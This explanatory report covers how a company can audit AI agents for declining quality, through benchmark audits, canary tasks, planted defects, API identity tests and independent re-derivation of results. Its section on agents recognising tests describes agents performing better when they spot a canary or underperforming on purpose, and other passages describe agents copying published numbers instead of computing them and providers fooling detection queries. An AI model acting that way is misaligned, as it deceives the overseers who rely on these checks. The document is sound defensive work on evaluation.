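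The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, and those are more likely to have unfair tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 16%. The audit also had little chance of finding tests that were too lenient, since a model would usually pass those.

Auditing only the failures can make a score less accurate. Suppose the company's experts find that 20 of the 100 failed tasks in its evaluation were correct, and the company raises the score from 80% to 84%. If 40 of the 400 passes were wrong, the true score is 76%. The company should have experts re-mark a random sample of both passes and failures.

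OpenAI also found that SWE-bench Verified had leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models over up to 15 turns, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems. The 31 problems make up 6% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by about that much in six months. A gain of that size can't be taken as evidence of better programming, though this doesn't prove that leakage caused it.

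OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Engineers judged 249 broken, with five people reviewing each task. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

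Unlike the 59.4%, this is a share of the whole public set, but it leaves out any faults among the 445 tasks that passed the filter. If experts had checked a random sample of 60 of those and found them all sound, the rule of three would put the share of faulty tasks among the 445 at no more than about 5%, or 22 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That range doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, which also includes tests that are too easy to pass.

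The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, and models may have guessed or remembered what the other tests required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

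The third audit covered FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in the June update. Together these make up 42% of the original 350 problems, so this figure does describe the whole benchmark.

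After the corrections, all the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Either version of the test would have worked for comparing two models, but someone tracking one model over time would have seen a sudden improvement in June that came entirely from the change in the test. To continue a chart after such an update, a developer has to run at least one old model on the corrected version.

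### Keeping new tasks comparable

Replacing tasks regularly limits the damage from leaks, but the new tasks may be easier. The company can check by running an unchanged older model on every new set. Suppose its agents pass 80% of the new tasks in both January and July, while the older model passes 70% and then 78%. The agents' lead has shrunk from 10 points to 2, so they have probably gotten worse even though their score is the same. With 500 tasks in each set, chance alone typically changes the lead by up to 4 points, so the company should confirm the result on more tasks.

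The same older model can help detect leaked tasks. If the July agents beat it by 10 points on January's tasks but by only 2 on July's, they may have seen January's tasks in training. The company should be able to store and run the older model itself, so that a provider can't change or withdraw it.

The company should also track how varied the tasks are. Suppose its 500 tasks are ten variations on each of 50 ideas, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for traces from the same project then gives a variance 5.5 times as large as for 500 independent tasks, so the evaluation is about as precise as one with 91 independent tasks. It may also miss a decline in any kind of work that the 50 ideas leave out. Counting tasks by type and searching for near-duplicates before each update would expose both problems.

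### When agents write the evaluations

Writing hundreds of new tasks takes a lot of expert time, so a company may have its agents write them. An agent's misunderstandings could then end up in the tests as well as in its work. Suppose an agent misreads 5% of requests and writes its own tests from the same misreadings. The tests will pass all of that faulty work. If the share of misread requests doubles to 10%, the score stays the same, and the evaluation misses the kind of drift it should detect. A company that chooses between agents by their scores would also favour those that write lenient tests.

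Having agents check the tests is only a partial remedy. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers most often identified overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. People wrote those tests, so the audit doesn't measure how well agents write their own. But it suggests that agents more easily overlook the faults that let bad work pass.

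The company can have a different model or a person write the tests, and prevent the working agents from reading or editing them. The agents then can't tailor their work to the tests, and their misreadings no longer enter the tests automatically. But if the test writer is a similar model that shares half of the agents' misreadings, the tests still pass faulty work on 2.5% of tasks, and on 5% after the agents' error rate doubles. The test writer can also drift when the company updates it.

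Tests written by people need checking too, since experts had already screened SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI found its faults. Whoever writes a test, the company can try it on a few solutions known to be right and a few known to be wrong. The right ones should differ in design, so that a test that requires one particular function name will reject some of them. The wrong ones should include incomplete fixes, which a lenient test would accept. The company can rerun these solutions after every change to the test. People should decide which solutions are right, because a model that misread the task in the same way as the test writer would mark the same faulty work as correct.

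## Canary tasks: planting work whose right answer is known

A *canary task* is a task with a known right answer that an auditor slips into an agent's ordinary work. The agent receives it through its usual queue, with its usual tools and permissions. If the agent can't tell it apart from real work, the result reflects daily performance better than a separate evaluation would. An auditor can test reviewers similarly, by planting a known defect in a finished trace and checking whether the reviewer flags it.

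### Tasks that measure the agent

The auditor first collects tasks that resemble the company's own work in type, length and wording. In *Benchmarking the agents that write our code*, Fullscript describes how it builds such tasks for coding agents. The agent sees the problem statement and the repository instructions that a human would have, while the grader keeps the reference fix and the hidden tests. Some tasks cover the ordinary range of the job. Others contain a subtle trap, such as a requirement that unit tests alone won't catch, and Fullscript finds that these are where models differ. Before a task enters the set, its hidden test must fail on the unfixed code.

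That check shows that the test can detect the original fault. The test may still reject good solutions, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Wrong answer keys also make drift harder to detect. If the tests for 10% of the canaries reject every solution, a fall in the true pass rate from 90% to 85% appears as a fall from 81% to 76.5%, and the auditor needs about twice as many canaries to detect it.

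Next, the auditor releases the canaries into the queue at random times and intercepts the results before anyone merges the code or sends a report to a customer. The auditor should also log how much memory and time each run had. Anthropic points out that two agents with different resources and time limits aren't taking the same test, so a lower score may come from slower servers.

Suppose the invented company's agents normally pass 90% of its canaries. Detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250 canaries, using the sample-size formula from the section on random samples with the same 5% false-alarm chance and 80% power. At $10 a run, the canaries cost $2,500. If the company places 50 a week among its 10,000 tasks, it has enough results after five weeks.

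Detecting the rise in defects from 2% to 3% took 1,400 expert reads and $70,000. Canaries look much cheaper, partly because automatic tests do the grading and the company has chosen harder tasks, on which a weaker agent loses more points. The comparison assumes that whatever causes the extra defects in real work also lowers the pass rate on canaries. An agent that has become careless with customer addresses will still pass 90% of the canaries if none of them involves an address.

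The $2,500 also leaves out the cost of writing the canaries. If writing and verifying each one takes $200 of an expert's time, 250 canaries cost $50,000, so the company will want to reuse them.

### Repeating items or replacing them

Reusing the same canaries reveals change better than writing fresh ones, because the difficulty stays the same. Suppose the company runs the same set in January and July, and 7% of the canaries go from pass to fail while 2% go from fail to pass, so the pass rate falls by five points. About 220 canaries give an 80% chance of detecting this drop, because the auditor only has to compare the two groups that changed. With fresh canaries in both months, the auditor would need about 540 each time, since one set may be harder than the other by chance.

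The disadvantage is that repeated items leak. An agent with a memory may have stored its earlier solution, another agent may find that solution in the repository, and a developer who trains a new model on the company's traces will train it on the canaries too.

The company can compromise by replacing a quarter of the set each month. The auditor should also retire canaries whose right answer has changed and those that every agent passes, because the latter can show a decline but never an improvement. The auditor can run an unchanged older model on the canaries to check whether the replacements are easier and whether the old ones have leaked.

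### Public trackers

Several groups outside the AI companies run fixed tasks every day to see whether commercial models get worse. Their samples are usually small. MarginLab's public tracker of Claude Code runs 50 programming tasks a day. If each task has a 50% chance of success, one day's score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Over 30 days, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points, so the tracker can reveal a lasting decline of a few points but can't reliably detect a decline that small in a single day.

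*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) introduced a daily benchmark of everyday tasks, such as reading information from an image or simple reasoning. It has just over 100 tests, all with exact answers, and a full run costs less than $50. In the second half of August 2026, scores varied enough from day to day to change the models' ranking, and the top three often swapped places.

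Chance could account for many of these changes, which Cummins-Mburu and colleagues describe as meaningful. With 100 tests and an 80% chance of passing each, a daily score can be eight points too high or too low. The noise is smaller if a model always passes some tests and always fails others. Running the benchmark several times on the same day would show how large the noise is, but the published design runs it only once a day.

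In an earlier trial of GardenBench, from 20 to 28 July, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance seemed to worsen within days. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing is consistent with the change causing the fall, but a nine-day trial can't establish that it did. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also cite an older and much larger drop in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers, from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. About a dozen questions would have been enough to detect a drop of that size.

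DailyBench, which tracked five models with a standard set of benchmarks, stopped after 40 days because it was too expensive, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

### Testing whether a provider still serves the same model

The company could run thousands of canaries to look for a change in quality, or it could test directly whether the model behind an API (the interface through which a customer's program uses a provider's model) is still the same. Chauvin and colleagues offer a much cheaper test for this narrower question.

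A language model gives every possible next token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens have a real chance, with scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the probability of the first is

P(first) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*))

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. When the two scores are exactly equal, the model picks each token half the time at any temperature. If a small change to the model then raises the first token's score 0.01 above the second's, the first token's probability rises to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At low temperature, a prompt with a tie can therefore reveal very small changes to the model. Without a tie, the model gives the same token before and after a small change, so the prompt is almost useless for detecting it.

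Chauvin and colleagues use the term *border inputs* for prompts with a tie for the most likely first token. To find them, their program sends very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different first tokens. It then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. For each later check, it sends five border inputs three times each and measures how far the answers differ from the reference. An unchanged model with an even tie will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

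The researchers tested this on nine small open models they had slightly altered, for instance with a little extra training. The method achieved an AUROC of 0.9, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and checking a model every hour would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier method that also used only the model's output reached 0.61 at that cost, and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

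They then checked 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. For one of the eight, a public changelog directly confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for an old model to an entirely different one. The sample contained only inexpensive services. The method also doesn't work on every service, since a broader search of 131 found border inputs for at most 78%. The researchers couldn't test two services because those hid the model's reasoning and with it the first token.

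Some providers also report the probabilities of the tokens their models choose. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these probabilities can reveal a change as small as one training step. However, only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *You've Changed* (2025) instead uses a standard statistical test to compare ordinary generated text from different dates, but this method needs more text. The paper suggests that developers share the cost by running common observatories.

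A dishonest provider could defeat some of these tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider might recognise specially built queries and send only those to the original model. Random single-token prompts would be easy to recognise. Queries that look like normal use are safer because they are harder to spot, which is also why canaries should look like real tasks.

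Identity tests can't show whether a changed model is better or worse, and a product can decline while the model stays the same. Anthropic says the three changes that hurt Claude Code in spring 2026 did not affect its API, so a test of the API would probably have found nothing. To catch the problems, a canary would have had to run through Claude Code in an affected setting, and one of the bugs would also have required a session that had been idle for an hour. The company can use a daily identity test to decide when to run a full set of canaries, but it should also run some on a fixed schedule.

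### Planted defects that measure the reviewers

To measure how well reviewers catch faults, the auditor adds one, such as a wrong unit in a table, to a trace that experts have confirmed as sound. Mutation testing measures a program's tests in the same way, by adding faults to the program. The rest of the trace has to match the edit. If the auditor changes a line of code but leaves the old test output in the trace, a reviewer may notice the mismatch and never look at the code. A second expert should confirm that the fault is real, and the auditor should keep a private list of all planted faults so that none ends up in the company's products.

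The auditor then mixes these traces with ordinary ones. If a reviewer flags 40 of 50 planted defects, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The auditor can use this estimate in the earlier correction for missed defects. The 50 extra reads cost $50 with the model reviewer and $2,500 with an expert.

A much smaller set can detect a serious loss of sensitivity. In the earlier two-stage audit, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 53% completely hid the defect rate's drift from 2% to 3%. About 20 planted defects would have an 80% chance of revealing that fall, at a cost of $20 in model reads.

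The auditor also needs traces known to be sound in order to measure false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything would find every planted defect. Crowdsourcing platforms, which pay many people small sums to label data, similarly mix in questions with known answers to find workers who are guessing. Someone who guesses "yes" or "no" at random has about a 5% chance of getting at least 8 of 10 questions right, and a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of 20.

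Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s that programmers use planted defects to estimate how many real ones remain. His formula is

real defects ≈ real defects found × (planted defects / planted defects found)

If the reviewer who found 40 of the 50 planted defects also found 12 real ones, the estimated total number of real defects is 12 × 50/40, or 15, so about three remain undetected. Uncertainty in the reviewer's detection rate alone gives a range of about 13 to 18 for that total.

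Mills's formula assumes that planted and real defects are equally hard to find. People tend to plant defects they can easily think of, and a reviewer can think of them too. If the reviewer finds 80% of the planted defects but only half of the real ones, 12 of the 24 real defects remain, rather than the formula's three. The auditor can reduce this error by copying real defects from past work. Copying only those that earlier reviewers missed would bias the estimate the other way, because they are harder to find than average. It is better to mix defects that reviewers caught with defects that users later reported. Scoring the two groups separately shows how much the estimate depends on the mixture.

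### How planted threats affect airport screeners

Airports have used planted items on a large scale. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the security officer reports it, the system immediately tells them the threat was fictional. Real threats are so rare that officers would otherwise get almost no feedback, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Airports also use the results to measure each officer's performance, and officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

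People are more likely to miss things because they are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people detected a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. The company's experts find a defect in one trace out of 50, which is also 2%.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help students find rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets in an ordinary session and 75.6% in a session that also included planted targets with feedback. False alarms didn't increase significantly.

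The improvement was limited to the kinds of target the researchers planted. In another experiment, students searched for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were one letter, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often but didn't examine more shapes overall, which may explain the result.

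Letters on a screen are very different from agent traces, and the real targets were several times as common as the company's defects, but the result suggests that planting defects can change how well reviewers find them. If an expert finds 68% of defects normally and 76% while the auditor is planting some, the 76% doesn't apply to earlier reads with no planted defects. Planting only unit errors may also make reviewers better at finding unit errors but not other defects. A model that reads each trace in a new session can't detect that defects have become more common, so this effect should only occur in human reviewers and models that read many traces together.

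### Blind tests in a forensic laboratory

Forensic laboratories regularly test their analysts, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that this may inflate accuracy, because people can behave differently during a test. In a national study from 1977, laboratories missed more findings and reported more false ones on samples disguised as real cases than on declared tests.

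*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center disguises its tests as real cases. A separate quality division invents a case, prepares the evidence and submits it through the police property room. By 2018 the laboratory aimed for blind tests to equal about 5% of each section's monthly casework. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, it completed 901 blind tests, all satisfactorily, and analysts recognised 51 of them as tests.

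Without those 51, and without 40 firearms checks whose examiners knew they were taking part, 810 satisfactory results remain. By the rule of three, the error rate was probably below about 0.4%. But "satisfactory" referred mainly to the final result. In one case, staff overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and in another, an analyst captured only part of some text messages. The laboratory changed its procedures after both, though neither counted as a failure. The company would similarly miss some faults if it scored only the agent's final answer.

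Analysts recognised tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and fingerprints on a crowbar were where nobody would normally hold it. Two colleagues who sat near each other noticed that their drug samples had almost identical readings. The quality division then wrote less neatly, gave similar samples to analysts who didn't sit together, and used real drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. It also gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess, so that they would explain what had given it away.

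Analysts recognised about 3% of completed tests in toxicology and 11% in seized drugs, the two sections with the most tests. These figures include only tests that analysts reported recognising, so the real shares may be higher. Preparing good tests was also difficult, and Hundl and colleagues traced every unexpected blind test result to the preparation. In one case, the quality division had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both. Supplies were cheap for most sections but cost almost $29,000 for toxicology in 2018, and running the programme takes at least two full-time staff.

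### When the agent recognises the test

An AI agent may also notice that a task is a test, which is the most serious objection to canaries. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026, frontier models could often recognise that they were being evaluated.

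Whether agents recognise canaries matters if they then behave differently. Suppose the company's agents recognise half the canaries and still pass 90% of those, while their pass rate on the rest falls to 85%. The overall pass rate falls only to 87.5%. To detect that drop, the company would need about 950 canaries, nearly four times the original 250, and the runs would cost $9,500. If the agents recognised only 20.6% of the canaries, about 390 would be enough.

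Adding more canaries doesn't help if the agents try harder when they recognise one. For example, the agents may recognise none of the canaries at first and pass 90%. Later they may recognise half, passing 95% of those and 85% of the rest. The overall pass rate is still 90%, so the canaries show no decline. An agent could also do worse on purpose when it recognises a test, for instance to appear less capable than it is.

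The company can estimate how many canaries its agents recognise by mixing them with real tasks and asking the same model which are tests. If the model picks out 60% of the canaries and wrongly picks 10% of the real tasks, correcting for false alarms gives a recognition rate of about 56%. This estimate may be too high, because the model may notice more when asked than it does during ordinary work. Counting mentions of tests in the agent's reasoning may give too low an estimate, because an agent can notice a test without writing it down.

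Li and colleagues found two ways in which such measurements can mislead. First, the choice of model that produced the real transcripts used for comparison accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the results and could change which models appeared most aware. Second, a prompt that worked well for questioning one model could do little better than chance on another. The company should therefore compare canaries with real traces from the same agent and try several prompts before concluding that its canaries are well hidden.

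Taking canaries from past work makes them harder to recognise, just as using real evidence did in Houston. The company can restore its code to its state before an old repair and give the agent the original request, with its typing errors and missing details. It has to remove later versions from the history, or the agent may find the answer there. Old dates and outdated software libraries could still reveal the test, so recent tasks are better. Tasks also need an answer that people have since confirmed, which excludes much open-ended work.

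Once the company knows what gives its canaries away, it shouldn't train its agents on that information. Rewarding a model during training for spotting tests would teach it to recognise them. The Houston laboratory could safely reward people for spotting tests because it used their explanations to improve later ones.

The company can also compare its canary results with the defect rate in its random sample of real work. If defects rise while the canary pass rate stays the same, the AI may be recognizing the canaries, or the new defects may be of a kind the canaries don't cover. Traces of the defective tasks can help distinguish these explanations, because they show what kind of work went wrong and whether any canary resembles it.

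## Redoing selected results independently

Unlike canary tasks, most of the invented company's real work has no answer key. The company can still check a real result by *re-derivation*, which means producing it again from its raw materials without using the first attempt. This can expose a wrong result even if its trace reads well.

Suppose an agent analyses the company's invoices and reports that customers who get a reminder email pay three days sooner. An expert reviewing its trace sees the step "removed invoices with no payment date", takes it for ordinary data cleaning and passes the trace. But the company started sending reminders only recently, so the slow payers who got one haven't paid yet, and removing unpaid invoices leaves mostly quick payers in the reminder group. A second agent redoes the analysis with the unpaid invoices included and finds almost no difference between the groups,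 so at least one of the two results must be wrong.

### Four ways to redo a result

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *reproduction*, which uses the original data, from *replication*, which uses new data. Reproduction can mean running the original code again or writing new code from a description of the method. It can also mean making different but reasonable choices with the same data to see whether the conclusion holds. Another option is to test the conclusion by a different method.

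| Way to redo a result | Faults it can expose | Faults it leaves untouched | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same code again | Missing files, mistyped figures, numbers that no code produced | Errors in the code, the data or the method | Usually a little computing |
| Write a new analysis of the same data | Coding errors, doubtful choices | Errors in the data or in the shared instructions | $10 for an agent, far more for an expert |
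| Collect new data and repeat the analysis | Chance findings, errors in the old data | Flaws in the method | Weeks or months |
| Use another method | Flaws in the first method | Assumptions that both methods share | Varies, often the highest |

Running the agent's code again would give the same three-day figure. An analysis of the next quarter's invoices could repeat the error too, if the analyst again removed the unpaid ones. The company could instead send reminders to a random half of its customers and compare how many in each half have paid after 60 days. That would avoid the error, but it wouldn't show whether reminders annoy customers into leaving, because both methods measure only payments.

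Rerunning the original code is a sensible first check because it takes the least work. If the code no longer runs, or gives a different number, nobody needs to collect new invoices to know that something is wrong.

### Comparing two attempts

The company picks some results at random to estimate how often its results are wrong, and adds others that a lot of later work depends on. It must hide the original answer from whoever redoes the work. In early versions of their system, Kohler and colleagues found that agents often copied published results when they could see them. So they had a model extract each paper's methods without the numbers, and gave the agents blank copies of the tables to fill in. They also searched the runs for forbidden files and for results that an agent had typed in rather than calculated.

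In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code identified all ten as impossible when it had only the replication files. When it also had the published paper, it was right only 63.3% of the time, because it tended to report the paper's number instead. The wording of the prompt could also nudge agents into looking for an analysis that matched the published result. The company should therefore avoid telling the second agent what result anyone hopes for.

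Hiding everything prevents a worker from catching some of their own mistakes by comparing intermediate figures with the originals. The company could, for example, reveal the number of invoices in the raw file. But if it revealed the number left after cleaning, the second agent might remove the unpaid invoices to match it.

Before the second attempt starts, the company should write down how large a difference counts as a disagreement. Otherwise staff can choose a rule afterwards that favours the answer they prefer. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a large project in which the replication success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success.

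When two attempts disagree, an expert compares them step by step to find where they diverge. It helps if the expert doesn't know which attempt came first. A model can help find the divergence, but it is worse at deciding which attempt was wrong. Kohler and colleagues had a model do both tasks, then had people check a sample. The people confirmed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful, but agreed with only 33 of 49 verdicts on the cause and were unsure about another 10.

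When two workers disagree, often neither has made an obvious mistake. In that study, disagreements most often arose because a paper left out a detail, such as which number in the data stood for Democrats. One agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. A disagreement like this shows that the company's instructions are incomplete, even if the original result is right.

Once an expert confirms an error, the company has to find what else it affected. Traces record which files each agent opened, so staff can search for work that used the reminder result, and then for later work that relied on it indirectly. They should also look for other errors with the same cause. If the agent routinely removes unpaid invoices, every analysis of payment times may be wrong, including those outside the sample.

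### When both attempts make the same mistake

Suppose the company has agents redo 100 results for $1,000, and each result has a 5% chance of being wrong. If *w* is the chance that a result is wrong and *s* is the chance that the second attempt repeats the error, the chance of exposing at least one error in *n* results is

1 − [1 − *w*(1 − *s*)]^*n*

If the second attempt repeats an error 40% of the time, redoing the work reveals an average of three of the five expected errors, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95%. If it repeats errors 90% of the time, the average falls to 0.5 and the chance of finding at least one falls to 39%.

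Agreement is also weaker evidence when the two attempts share most of their errors. Suppose 5 of 100 results are wrong, and the second attempt makes no new errors. If it repeats 40% of the original errors, about 2 of the 97 matching results are still wrong, or 2%. If it repeats 90%, about 4.5% of the matching results are wrong, barely below the original 5%.

If the working and checking agents share 40% of their errors, the company would need to repeat about 2,350 tasks to detect a rise in the defect rate from 2% to 3%. That would cost $23,500, plus the cost of settling disagreements. If they share 90%, it would need to repeat about 14,300 tasks, more than its agents complete in a week. Both figures assume that every defect changes the result, which isn't true of clumsy code. The check would also miss the drift if the proportion of shared errors rose from 40% to 60% just as the defect rate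 rose to 3%, because the rate of exposed errors would stay at 1.2%. This could happen if the company moved its working and checking agents to the same new model.

The method depends on how independent the second attempt is. The classic evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

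The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255, ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of them. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

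Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed all of those too. Another Irvine program failed 9,656 tests but only 36 of those 323, so it would have been the better check on the Virginia program even though it was much less reliable overall. The experiment covered one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson conclude that reliability estimates have to allow for shared faults, not that N-version programming doesn't work.

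Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the other, with 349 models and more answer choices, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, as did more capable models in another 2025 study that Kim and colleagues cite.

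These figures count only questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't the shared error rate in the company's example. If a second model fails two thirds of the questions that the first one fails, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it repeats 40% of the first model's errors. Open-ended work also has many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice test, so two agents are less likely to match by chance, though they may still match because they share a misconception.

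Using another company's model helps less than one might expect. After Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy and other features, models from the same company matched on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The models studied date from 2025 or earlier, but the link with accuracy gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

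A person is more likely to have different blind spots. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a comparison of three image models and two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin. The models succeeded or failed together more often than expected on darker skin, and the researchers didn't find this racial difference in the dermatologists. The test was small and used older models, and people also share mistakes with one another, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

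A second run of the same model can catch accidental slips, and another company's model can also catch some of the first model's habitual errors. The company can reserve people for redoing results where a misconception shared by the models would do serious damage. It should also vary the instructions and data it provides for the second attempt, because a different model or person may well repeat an error that came from mistaken instructions or a bad table.

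The company can estimate the shared error rate with canaries. If its agent fails 25 of 250 canaries and the checking model gives the same wrong answer on 10 of those 25, the shared rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 61%. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish the two cases in the example, provided the agent's errors on canaries resemble its errors in real work.

### Double programming and large replication projects

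Clinical trials have long used a form of re-derivation called *double programming*. Two programmers work separately from the same specification, each writing code to produce a dataset or table, and then compare their outputs. Gupta and Sabat Stofsel (2025) call it the "gold standard" for checking trial datasets, but argue that newer technology may have made it outdated. They point out that the US drug regulator, the FDA, requires companies to validate their datasets and results but doesn't prescribe how. Sabat Stofsel runs a vendor in this field, so he has a commercial interest in alternatives.

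Double programming's reputation seems to rest more on custom than on measurement. In *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation*, Zheng wrote that no research existed on its reliability, and used a mathematical model to calculate the chance of errors that the comparison can't detect. The model's accuracy depends on its assumptions about how often two programmers make the same mistake, a rate that surprised Knight and Leveson.

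Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing *N* independent versions of a program costs around *N* times as much as writing one, though cheap model-written code has revived interest in the idea. Trial statisticians have looked for ways to do less checking. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and Stocken, 2024) matches the amount of checking to the risk. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000) proposes verifying a sample of records instead of comparing two complete sets. Both ideas suit the company, which can't afford to repeat every task.

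Replication with new data takes far more work. Saunders reports in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)* that the project behind the thirteen success criteria ran for seven years and involved 865 researchers, who examined 3,900 papers. For the replications, they tested 274 claims from 164 papers, usually with samples large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55.1%. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

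This doesn't mean that 45% of the original claims were wrong. The project chose only positive results, and some will look weaker the second time because luck helped them the first time. The company would see the same thing if it repeated only its agents' most impressive findings, so it shouldn't count every smaller number as an error.

Reproducing results takes many people, even when the data already exist. *PaperRepro* (2026) gives the example of 110 social science papers that took 347 researchers to reproduce, about three per paper.

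### How well agents reproduce papers

Agents have made the less demanding forms of re-derivation much easier. Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents the original code and data for 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. The tasks were all ones whose results were identical in three manual runs, plus ten impossible ones. Kohler and colleagues gave agents the harder problem of writing the analyses for 48 papers from the data and a description of the methods.

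*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of the three tests and covers 100 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference. It takes one result from each paper and sets the target, tolerance and computing budget before any agent starts. A separate model then grades the logs and outputs instead of relying on the agents' reports.

| Study | What the agent receives | Success |
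|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Code and data | Claude Code: 93.4% of tasks, 78.0% of papers. Codex: 62.1% and 35.8% |
| Kohler and colleagues | Data and a description of the methods | 75% to 91% of the coefficients produced had the right sign |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper, code, data and trained model | 41% of papers for the best agent |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | The same without the trained model | 27% |
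| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper and public data, without code | 15% |

Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time, so the 75% to 91% is less impressive than it looks. But more than 80% of the coefficients the best agent produced were also within 1.96 standard errors of the original, a much stricter test. The standard error is the original paper's measure of its uncertainty.

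Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so their rates are probably lower than the strongest agents of 2026 would achieve. The four agents they tested cost an average of $12.21 a run, close to the $10 in the company's example. Including failed runs, the cost was $66 per confirmed reproduction. More computing might not have helped, because failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their budget. In 63 of 400 runs, the main problem was that the agent rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper.

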